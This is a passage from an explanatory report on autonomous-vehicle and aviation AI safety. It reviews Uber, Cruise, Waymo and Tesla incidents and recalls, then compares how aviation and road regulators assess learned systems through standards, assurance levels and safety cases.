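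The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. The software's unstable classification is typical of a learned classifier, though the report does not explain why the classification kept changing. Engineers, however, had chosen to discard the history and delay the braking. Either a steadier network or better rules might have saved Herzberg.

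### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent investigated for Cruise and published their findings in January 2024. They found that the software had misjudged the pedestrian's position and registered a collision with the side of the car instead of the front. The car was programmed to pull over after a side collision, so it dragged her about 20 feet. One of the car's cameras had her legs in view the whole time, but the software did not recognise them.

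Pulling over would have been reasonable if the software had registered the collision correctly, but it had not, and the maneuver caused harm. As with the monitors described earlier, a sound rule failed because its input was wrong.

Cruise recalled 950 cars. It estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That tenfold range reflects how hard it is to estimate frequency from a single accident. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, which later fined it $1.5 million. Outsiders who depend on the company's account can therefore misunderstand even a well-recorded accident.

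### Waymo and school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the single media report that led the agency to open an investigation in October 2025. A Waymo car in Atlanta had stopped for a bus, then driven around it while children were getting off. Because Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

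Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars that December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that it had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, and that a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

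The older feature for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour until an update to another part of the system made it dangerous. Such side effects make it hard to reuse test results from earlier versions. Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while studying a rise in cars passing school buses. They updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

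The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when children were arriving and leaving. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo refused because it believed the new software already performed better than human drivers. The district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

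### A wrong answer from a person

The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one on 12 January 2026, two months after the update. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

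The car stopped correctly and a person gave it the wrong answer, so this incident does not prove that Waymo had misdiagnosed the original fault. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its account does not explain why the software needed a person's answer. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so a Waymo car can break this law and still drive no worse than the traffic around it.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether a software update had worked as a remedy. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools had recorded 19 school bus violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says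 Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This is weak evidence that the update worked, since schools close for the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or an officer records it.

None of these numbers is a failure rate. If Waymo's cars had met 1,000 stopped school buses, 25 violations would be a failure rate of 2.5%. If they had met 100,000, the rate would be 0.025%. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. With such a count, the rule of three could be applied after a fix, and 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars fail less than once in 1,000 encounters.

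### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads, a car with this defect might slow for a flooded lane without stopping, and could then lose control.

Waymo responded the same day by restricting when and where its cars could drive, using weather controls and changes to their maps. The recall covered 3,791 cars. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May, and NHTSA required an amended report describing that remedy.

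### Roadworks on freeways

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to its operations. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again. In June it recalled all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a person inside, as described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

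The first version of the report described the remedy only in general terms. The amended July 2026 version lists software changes to recognise roadworks better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it may already be inside them. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote workers more ways to help. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

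The problem recurred, and Waymo's next recall lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to get around California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

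The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". The DMV acted because the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo said the incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. It also stopped its driverless freeway service in other states.

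On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes and had no permanent remedy yet. The other follows a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November. The car may have stopped applying the officer's instruction once it lost sight of the officer, much as Uber's software ignored Herzberg's earlier positions, but Waymo's public statement does not settle this.

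| Recall | Cars | Immediate response | Permanent remedy | Later incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update, no limit on service | The same update | Most of those NHTSA identified |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits based on weather and maps | In development when filed | None in the filing |
| Freeway roadworks, June 2026 | 3,871 | Limits on freeway driving | Software and operational changes | 11 in closed lanes in October and November |
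| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No driverless freeway service | In development | None reported by 30 November |
| Officers directing traffic, November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update | The same update | None reported by 30 November |

### The causes Waymo stated

NHTSA's recall form has a box for describing the cause. Waymo left it blank in the school bus, flood and June roadworks filings, and again when it amended the roadworks filing in July. Readers have to look for any explanation in the description of the defect or the chronology of events.

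The school bus filing is the most informative because it traces the behaviour to a particular release and to how a change in prediction interacted with an existing driving priority. The prediction method may well be a neural network and the priority a hand-written rule, but the filing does not specify what either is.

According to the flood filing, the car detected the water and still drove into danger, so the error was at least partly in its response. Waymo does not explain whether the car misjudged the depth or whether its software was designed to slow down instead of stopping.

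According to the June roadworks filing, the cars entered the construction zone because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" because they failed to recognise the zone. These faults need different remedies, with changed priorities for the first and better perception for the second.

The wording may mean that some of the seven Bay Area cars failed in one way and some in the other, or that both faults occurred in the same car. Waymo may have been unable to tell the two faults apart, or it may have known more than it wrote. The filing is more definite about Phoenix, where it describes cars that did not recognise the closure signs. The remedy addressed both faults, so it does not show which one Waymo considered more important.

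Waymo may have had a diagnosis even though the box was blank, since companies have legal and commercial reasons to publish as little as possible. It planned to restrict freeway driving until it had identified the root causes, and it later let the cars return, so it presumably believed it had found them. An outsider cannot tell from the filing alone whether a company understands a failure or has only found a change that works on the recorded examples. The autumn incidents suggest that the diagnosis or the remedy was incomplete, although they may have had a different cause.

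NHTSA can demand more information, as it did in its 2025 letter to Waymo about school buses. The agency asked for causal factors, failure mechanisms and an explanation of the decisions behind each violation. Where video could not fully explain a car's behaviour, Waymo had to add views of the output of its perception and planning software. Failure to answer can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

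Such records could distinguish a missed cone from a wrong priority. Explaining why a network missed the cone would take further tests, such as rerunning the scene with parts of it changed. NHTSA's public categories are much coarser. Its acknowledgement of the roadworks recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), lists the faulty component only as self-driving software.

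### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies on a person to watch the road, so investigators have to consider both the software and its warnings to the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million cars, according to Xinhua's *US to investigate nearly 2.9 million "Full Self-Driving" Teslas*, an article about a separate inquiry into traffic violations.

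One of the crashes killed Johna Story, aged 71, on an Arizona highway in November 2023. Sun glare had contributed to an earlier accident there, and Story had got out of her car to help direct traffic when a Tesla using the system hit her. Tesla settled with her family in 2026 on undisclosed terms, according to ITHome's *Tesla settles first fatal FSD pedestrian case* (2026).

NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis in March 2026 and extended it to about 3.2 million cars. In the crashes it reviewed, the system had not detected common conditions that impaired its cameras, or had not warned the driver in time to react. NHTSA also found that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of crashes. Tesla replied that it had updated its camera hardware and improved its software.

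The weather benchmarks described earlier showed that poor visibility degrades camera networks. NHTSA also found a failure of monitoring. The system has to detect from its own camera images when those images are no longer good enough. If it does not, it may not warn the driver when the driver is most needed.

By July 2026 the inquiry covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. That month NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August, according to Kuaikeji's *NHTSA presses Tesla to hand over "Radar Saves Us" file* (2026). One request concerns an internal document about radar, which Tesla began removing from its cars in 2021. NHTSA thinks the document may reveal what Tesla knew about the weaknesses of relying on cameras alone. Another concerns a 2024 change that made the degraded-performance warning yellow instead of red and removed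 its sound.

An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. It could establish that the system and its warnings are defective without showing how often they fail. To calculate a failure rate, NHTSA would need to know how many miles the cars had driven in glare, fog and dust with the system on.

### Foreseeable scenes and narrower limits

School buses, floods, roadworks and police officers directing traffic are uncommon on any one trip, but they are well known, and learner drivers study most of them. Engineers could have listed these scenes in advance, and probably did, but a listed scene can still occur in forms that nobody tested.

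A large fleet encounters those forms quickly. If a scene occurs once in 100,000 miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week encounters it about 20 times a week, while a test programme that drives 10,000 miles a week would encounter it about once in ten weeks. Because every car runs much the same software, a weakness in one car is probably present in the rest. Waymo estimated in its school bus, flood and June roadworks filings that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect.

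Waymo first responded to the flood and freeway problems by narrowing the operational design domain. This is quick and does not require understanding the network, since an operator can keep cars off freeways without knowing why they drove through the cones. But the operator must be able to identify the boundary in advance, such as a road on a map or a storm in a forecast. A school bus can appear on almost any street, and an officer may direct traffic at any junction. Waymo dealt with those cases through software updates, although it could have avoided some school buses by accepting Austin's request.

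Narrower limits also reduce the evidence that a company collects about the excluded conditions. Before it reopens the freeways to Waymo's driverless service, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo can gather some of that evidence by testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel, as it still does, but a small test fleet will meet fewer closed lanes than the full driverless service did.

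## What aviation and road regulators accept as evidence

California wants proof that Waymo's cars can handle roadworks before it lets them back onto freeways without a driver. Most regulators have to decide what counts as proof before a learned system enters service. Specialists from industry and government help write the rules and tend not to extend them to areas where they cannot agree on a method, so the rules are a guide to what developers can now demonstrate. Aviation committees have so far covered only functions whose failure is unlikely to kill anyone. Road regulators let software do all the driving if the company can argue that it is safe and reports what happens afterwards.

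### The draft standard for learned parts of aircraft

The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It keeps the existing rules for aircraft systems, software and hardware and adds rules for the machine-learning constituent, which the two organizations define as one or more models plus the data processing needed to run them. Engineers assess the constituent as a single unit. In a runway detector, it would include the network, the code that resizes each camera image and the code that turns the network's output into runway coordinates. Assessing these together makes sense because a resizing error can ruin the output of a good network.

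Learning assurance is the counterpart of development assurance for a model that learns from data. For a runway detector, the process that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe would go roughly like this:

1. State what the constituent must do and where, such as finding the runway's edges to within a set error in daylight.
2. Collect and label images, check that they cover those conditions, and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
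3. Build and train the network.
4. Test it on the images set aside for this purpose.
5. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, and check that it still performs as well.
6. Test it as part of the complete system.

The fifth step matters because the training computers and the aircraft use different hardware and software. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers have to put the hardware and software together before they can confirm that the installed network matches the trained one, because examining each piece separately is not enough.

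### Why the draft stops at level C

The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. It also goes no higher than development assurance level C, so developers cannot use it for a function that the hazard analysis puts at level A or B. In its slides, the committee presents this as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee's members have not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

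The limit is close to what testing could support. A level C function usually has an allowed failure rate of about one in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, 300,000 failure-free hours would demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence, and 100 aircraft flying nonstop could log those hours in about four months. Demonstrating the target for catastrophic failures would take 10,000 times as long. Developers normally build the collision-avoidance software on today's airliners to level B, so a network that replaced it would be outside the standard.

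The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors, so it gives little guidance on deliberate attacks or on pilots who trust a network too much.

An SAE ballot on the draft of ED-324 closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. By late October, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

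According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a more basic objection, which is that the draft concentrates too much on how developers work and too little on the network they produce. In meetings with industry, the agency said it expects measurements of the finished network, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and its behaviour outside its operational design domain. The objection is reasonable, because a team can follow a careful process and still train a poor network, although measurements cover only the inputs tested.

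### EASA's levels of authority

EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by how much authority they have. It set out these levels in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific (EASA, 2026). The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting sensor data in the background |
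| 1 | Helps a person to perceive or decide | Recommending a cruising altitude |
| 2 | Acts automatically while a person oversees it | Taxiing the aircraft while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Acts with limited or no human intervention in real time | Flying a cargo drone without a pilot |

A driverless taxi would be at level 3, which aircraft are expected to reach much later. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA does not expect to approve any level 2 system before 2035 or, before 2050, any system that people cannot override.

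A level 1 system, which only advises the pilot, can still cause a crash if the pilot has no time to check bad advice before following it. EASA therefore considers how severe a failure would be as well as how much authority the system has, and it will initially reject any learned component at assurance level A or B.

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover AI levels 1 and 2 and include both supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which works without labelled answers. A certified system may not learn in service. Developers can retrain it on the ground, but they must then take the new version through a documented change process. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses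 by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

### What EASA wants developers to show

EASA sets out its detailed thinking in its Concept Paper, which is not binding but gives developers early notice of what the agency is likely to expect. Issue 2, from March 2024, lists "limits to human comprehension of the ML application behaviour" among the challenges of machine learning (EASA). Its definition of learning assurance requires evidence that a model has "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities".

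For generalisation, one objective asks developers for a bound, a number that limits how much worse the network could do in use than in testing. The simplest bound comes from a random test set that played no part in training. With n test inputs and confidence 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 test images, there is 99% confidence that the error rate in use would be at most 1.5 percentage points higher than in testing. A network that gets 1% of the test images wrong would therefore get at most 2.5% wrong in use, at the same confidence level.

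A bound based on the training images is far weaker, because the network has already adapted to them. The simplest version adds 0.69 to ln(1/δ) for every bit needed to store the network. For a network with 250,000 parameters of 32 bits each, or 8 million bits in total, the margin is about 167 percentage points even with a million training images, so the bound rules out no error rate. Tighter bounds exist, but they are hard to obtain for large networks. Both formulas assume that the images are a random sample of the conditions in use, so they do not cover distribution shift.

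The EU research project MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) looked for practical methods and published its final report in 2024. It studied generalisation, robustness and whether data are complete and representative, using speech recognition for air traffic control, damage inspection and ACAS Xu as test cases. The project gave developers methods and tools to combine, but no single test with an agreed pass mark. In September 2026, EASA still described these topics as central to making assurance practicable.

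Robustness covers both small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and adverse conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect developers to combine tests on difficult data with theoretical guarantees, and EASA is considering formal proofs and runtime monitors as evidence. This favours compact networks with few inputs, which verifiers handle well.

EASA suggests several techniques for explaining a neural network, including heat maps and rules extracted from the network. Some heat maps did poorly in the randomisation tests, so a developer who relies on one should also have to show that it reflects what the network computes. If full insight into a network isn't possible, EASA expects additional safety measures instead of refusing approval outright.

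The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if nobody can understand or track how they reach a decision. Taken literally, this criterion would exclude almost every deep network, including the small ones built for ACAS Xu.

### Advanced automation and credit for safety benefits

In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, and comments closed on 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and facts) and level 3, which EASA (2026) says could allow operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

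mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the opening chapters, describes how EASA proposes to make up for the missing link between requirements and weights. Developers would describe in detail the conditions that the system can handle, then show that it is operating within them. This description is a "proxy" for traceability. It can show that a runway detector was working in daylight, as intended, but not why it missed the runway. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center also found that developers had no further guidance on how to define these conditions, and proposed a method of their own in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

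The proposal also gives credit for accidents a system could prevent, whereas certification normally considers only the harm a system could do by failing. According to mefby, a system with a demonstrated net safety benefit could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never where failure would be catastrophic. Developers could gather some of the evidence in "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real data before anyone relies on it. They would gain flight experience without first having to prove the system safe enough to use.

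### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in service, and starts with the first. Its other principles, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them, include using existing safety methods where they work and gaining early experience where the risk is lower, for example with drones or cargo flights. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person and says that the people who design a system remain responsible for what it does.

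For its network that recommends cruising altitudes, for example, Collins Aerospace gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the training data and procedure, and test results. The two then agreed in writing on how this evidence would satisfy the existing rules. The function is only at level D, so the agreement shows that a regulator can assess a network whose failure would have minor effects. For more critical uses, the FAA's technical report of June 2026 still found the methods inadequate.

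### Four standards for cars

Carmakers use several voluntary standards, each written for a different kind of problem. The table applies them to a pedestrian detector.

| Standard | Question for the engineers | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2011, revised 2018) | What if a part or a program malfunctions? | A memory fault corrupts the camera image |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | What if everything works as designed, but the design is not good enough? | Low sun hides a pedestrian |
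| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Are the data, training and testing of the learned part adequate? | Few training images show wheelchair users |
| UL 4600 (2020) | Does the company have a complete, well-supported argument that the whole vehicle is safe? | Nobody considered passengers getting out into traffic |

ISO 26262 grades each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. Higher grades require more rigorous development. A driverless car has no driver to prevent the harm, so the third criterion cannot lower a hazard's grade.

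Automotive experts at workshops held by Borg and colleagues in Sweden agreed that ISO 26262, which relies on code that people can review, largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks. Borg and colleagues recommended that carmakers borrow methods from aerospace and surround networks with simpler "safety cages". The workshops gathered opinions from one country's industry before ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 were complete. They are good evidence of the gap those standards had to fill, but they don't show how well the standards fill it.

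ISO 21448 fits more of the failures in accident reports. Uber's car in Tempe did much of what it was designed to do, including waiting one second before braking. Engineers who use the standard classify scenarios as hazardous or not and as known or unknown, then try to reduce both the known and the unknown hazards. A fleet's records can help estimate how much is still unknown. If 50 of 10,000 recorded hazardous events are each the only one of their kind, a standard statistical estimate is that 50/10,000, or 0.5%, of future hazardous events will be of kinds not yet seen. This estimate does not measure how dangerous those events will be.

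### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists support from Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US. The rules come in two documents because countries belong to different treaties. One is a UN Regulation, under which an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and other countries recognise the approval. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries write into their own law.

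A manufacturer has to provide four main kinds of evidence:

- **Safety management system:** auditors check how the company manages safety from design to retirement.
- **Safety case:** the company sets out its argument, with evidence, that the system can drive safely.
- **Tests:** the company combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and shows that its simulators are credible.
- **Reports from service:** the company monitors its vehicles after approval and reports on their performance.

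At a session in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A fixed test would be easier to apply consistently, but a company could train its network to pass it, and success in a few chosen scenes is weak evidence of how the network would perform in others.

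The rules require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, but without a reliable crash rate for competent drivers, an assessor will have to judge many cases scene by scene.

Switzerland asked whether the requirements on an authority's expertise also apply to countries that accept another country's approval. The British representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. A weak assessment in one country could therefore lead to cars being allowed on the road in others.

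The UN Regulation will probably take effect in early 2027, because its treaty gives countries six months to object after the UN notifies them. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which seems too early for this regulation. The Global Technical Regulation has no force in a country until that country adopts it. China is already writing more detailed national rules based on the draft.

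### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve a model before sale. The standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and have traditionally left the quality of driving to the driver. States can require their own permits, which is how California could bar Waymo from its freeways.

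Under the UN Regulation, a company has to persuade an authority to approve a car before selling it, whereas in the US federal system NHTSA usually has to find a defect after the car is on the road. The difference may narrow, since, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the US representative welcomed the draft global rules in January 2026 and planned to publish them for public comment.

### Whether a safety case is sound or only persuasive

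UL 4600 and the UN rules both depend on a safety case, an argument whose top claim might be that a car is acceptably safe on the streets of Phoenix. Narrower claims support it, such as that the car detects pedestrians at night, and each needs evidence from tests, analysis or experience. UL 4600 lists topics that the argument has to address and calls for an independent assessment, but does not set a maximum crash rate.

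The format suits neural networks because a company can combine weak kinds of evidence and explain how each makes up for the others' gaps. But a reader who finds every step convincing may still be too confident in the conclusion. If an argument depends on 20 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 82%.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that writing a safety case encourages confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is, when they should be looking for ways it could fail. A well-known example is the British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people preparing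 it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases that concentrate on risk. In 2020, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed that a case should also record reasons to doubt each claim and how the company answered them. This helps if the assessor is independent and can add new doubts. An assessor who sees only evidence the manufacturer selected is in much the same position as NHTSA was when Cruise's first reports left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

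### Limiting the function or limiting the place

Before approving a learned system, aviation regulators limit what it may do. Road regulators let it do all the driving, but only in certain places and conditions, and they monitor the results.

Aviation's caution is easier to justify because airliners are already extremely safe with the pilots and conventional software that a neural network would replace. A network therefore has little room to improve safety, and one error could kill hundreds of people. But restricting networks to minor advice yields no operating data on critical tasks, so developers may never collect the evidence needed to justify lifting the restriction.

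Human drivers set a much lower standard. About 39,000 people died on US roads in 2024, so delaying a safer car leads to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated in a 2017 RAND report that allowing automated cars when they are only 10% safer than the average driver would, in most of the scenarios they modelled, save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. A robotaxi fleet also produces enough crashes and near misses for its operator to detect problems within weeks, and a car, unlike an aircraft in flight, can often stop.

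But the estimate assumes the 10% improvement, and a company launching its first driverless cars cannot yet have driven enough miles to demonstrate it. Until it has, other road users bear part of the risk without having agreed to it. Monitoring protects them only if the company reports problems fully and its fixes work. Fixes can fail, as when Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after a recall meant to stop them.
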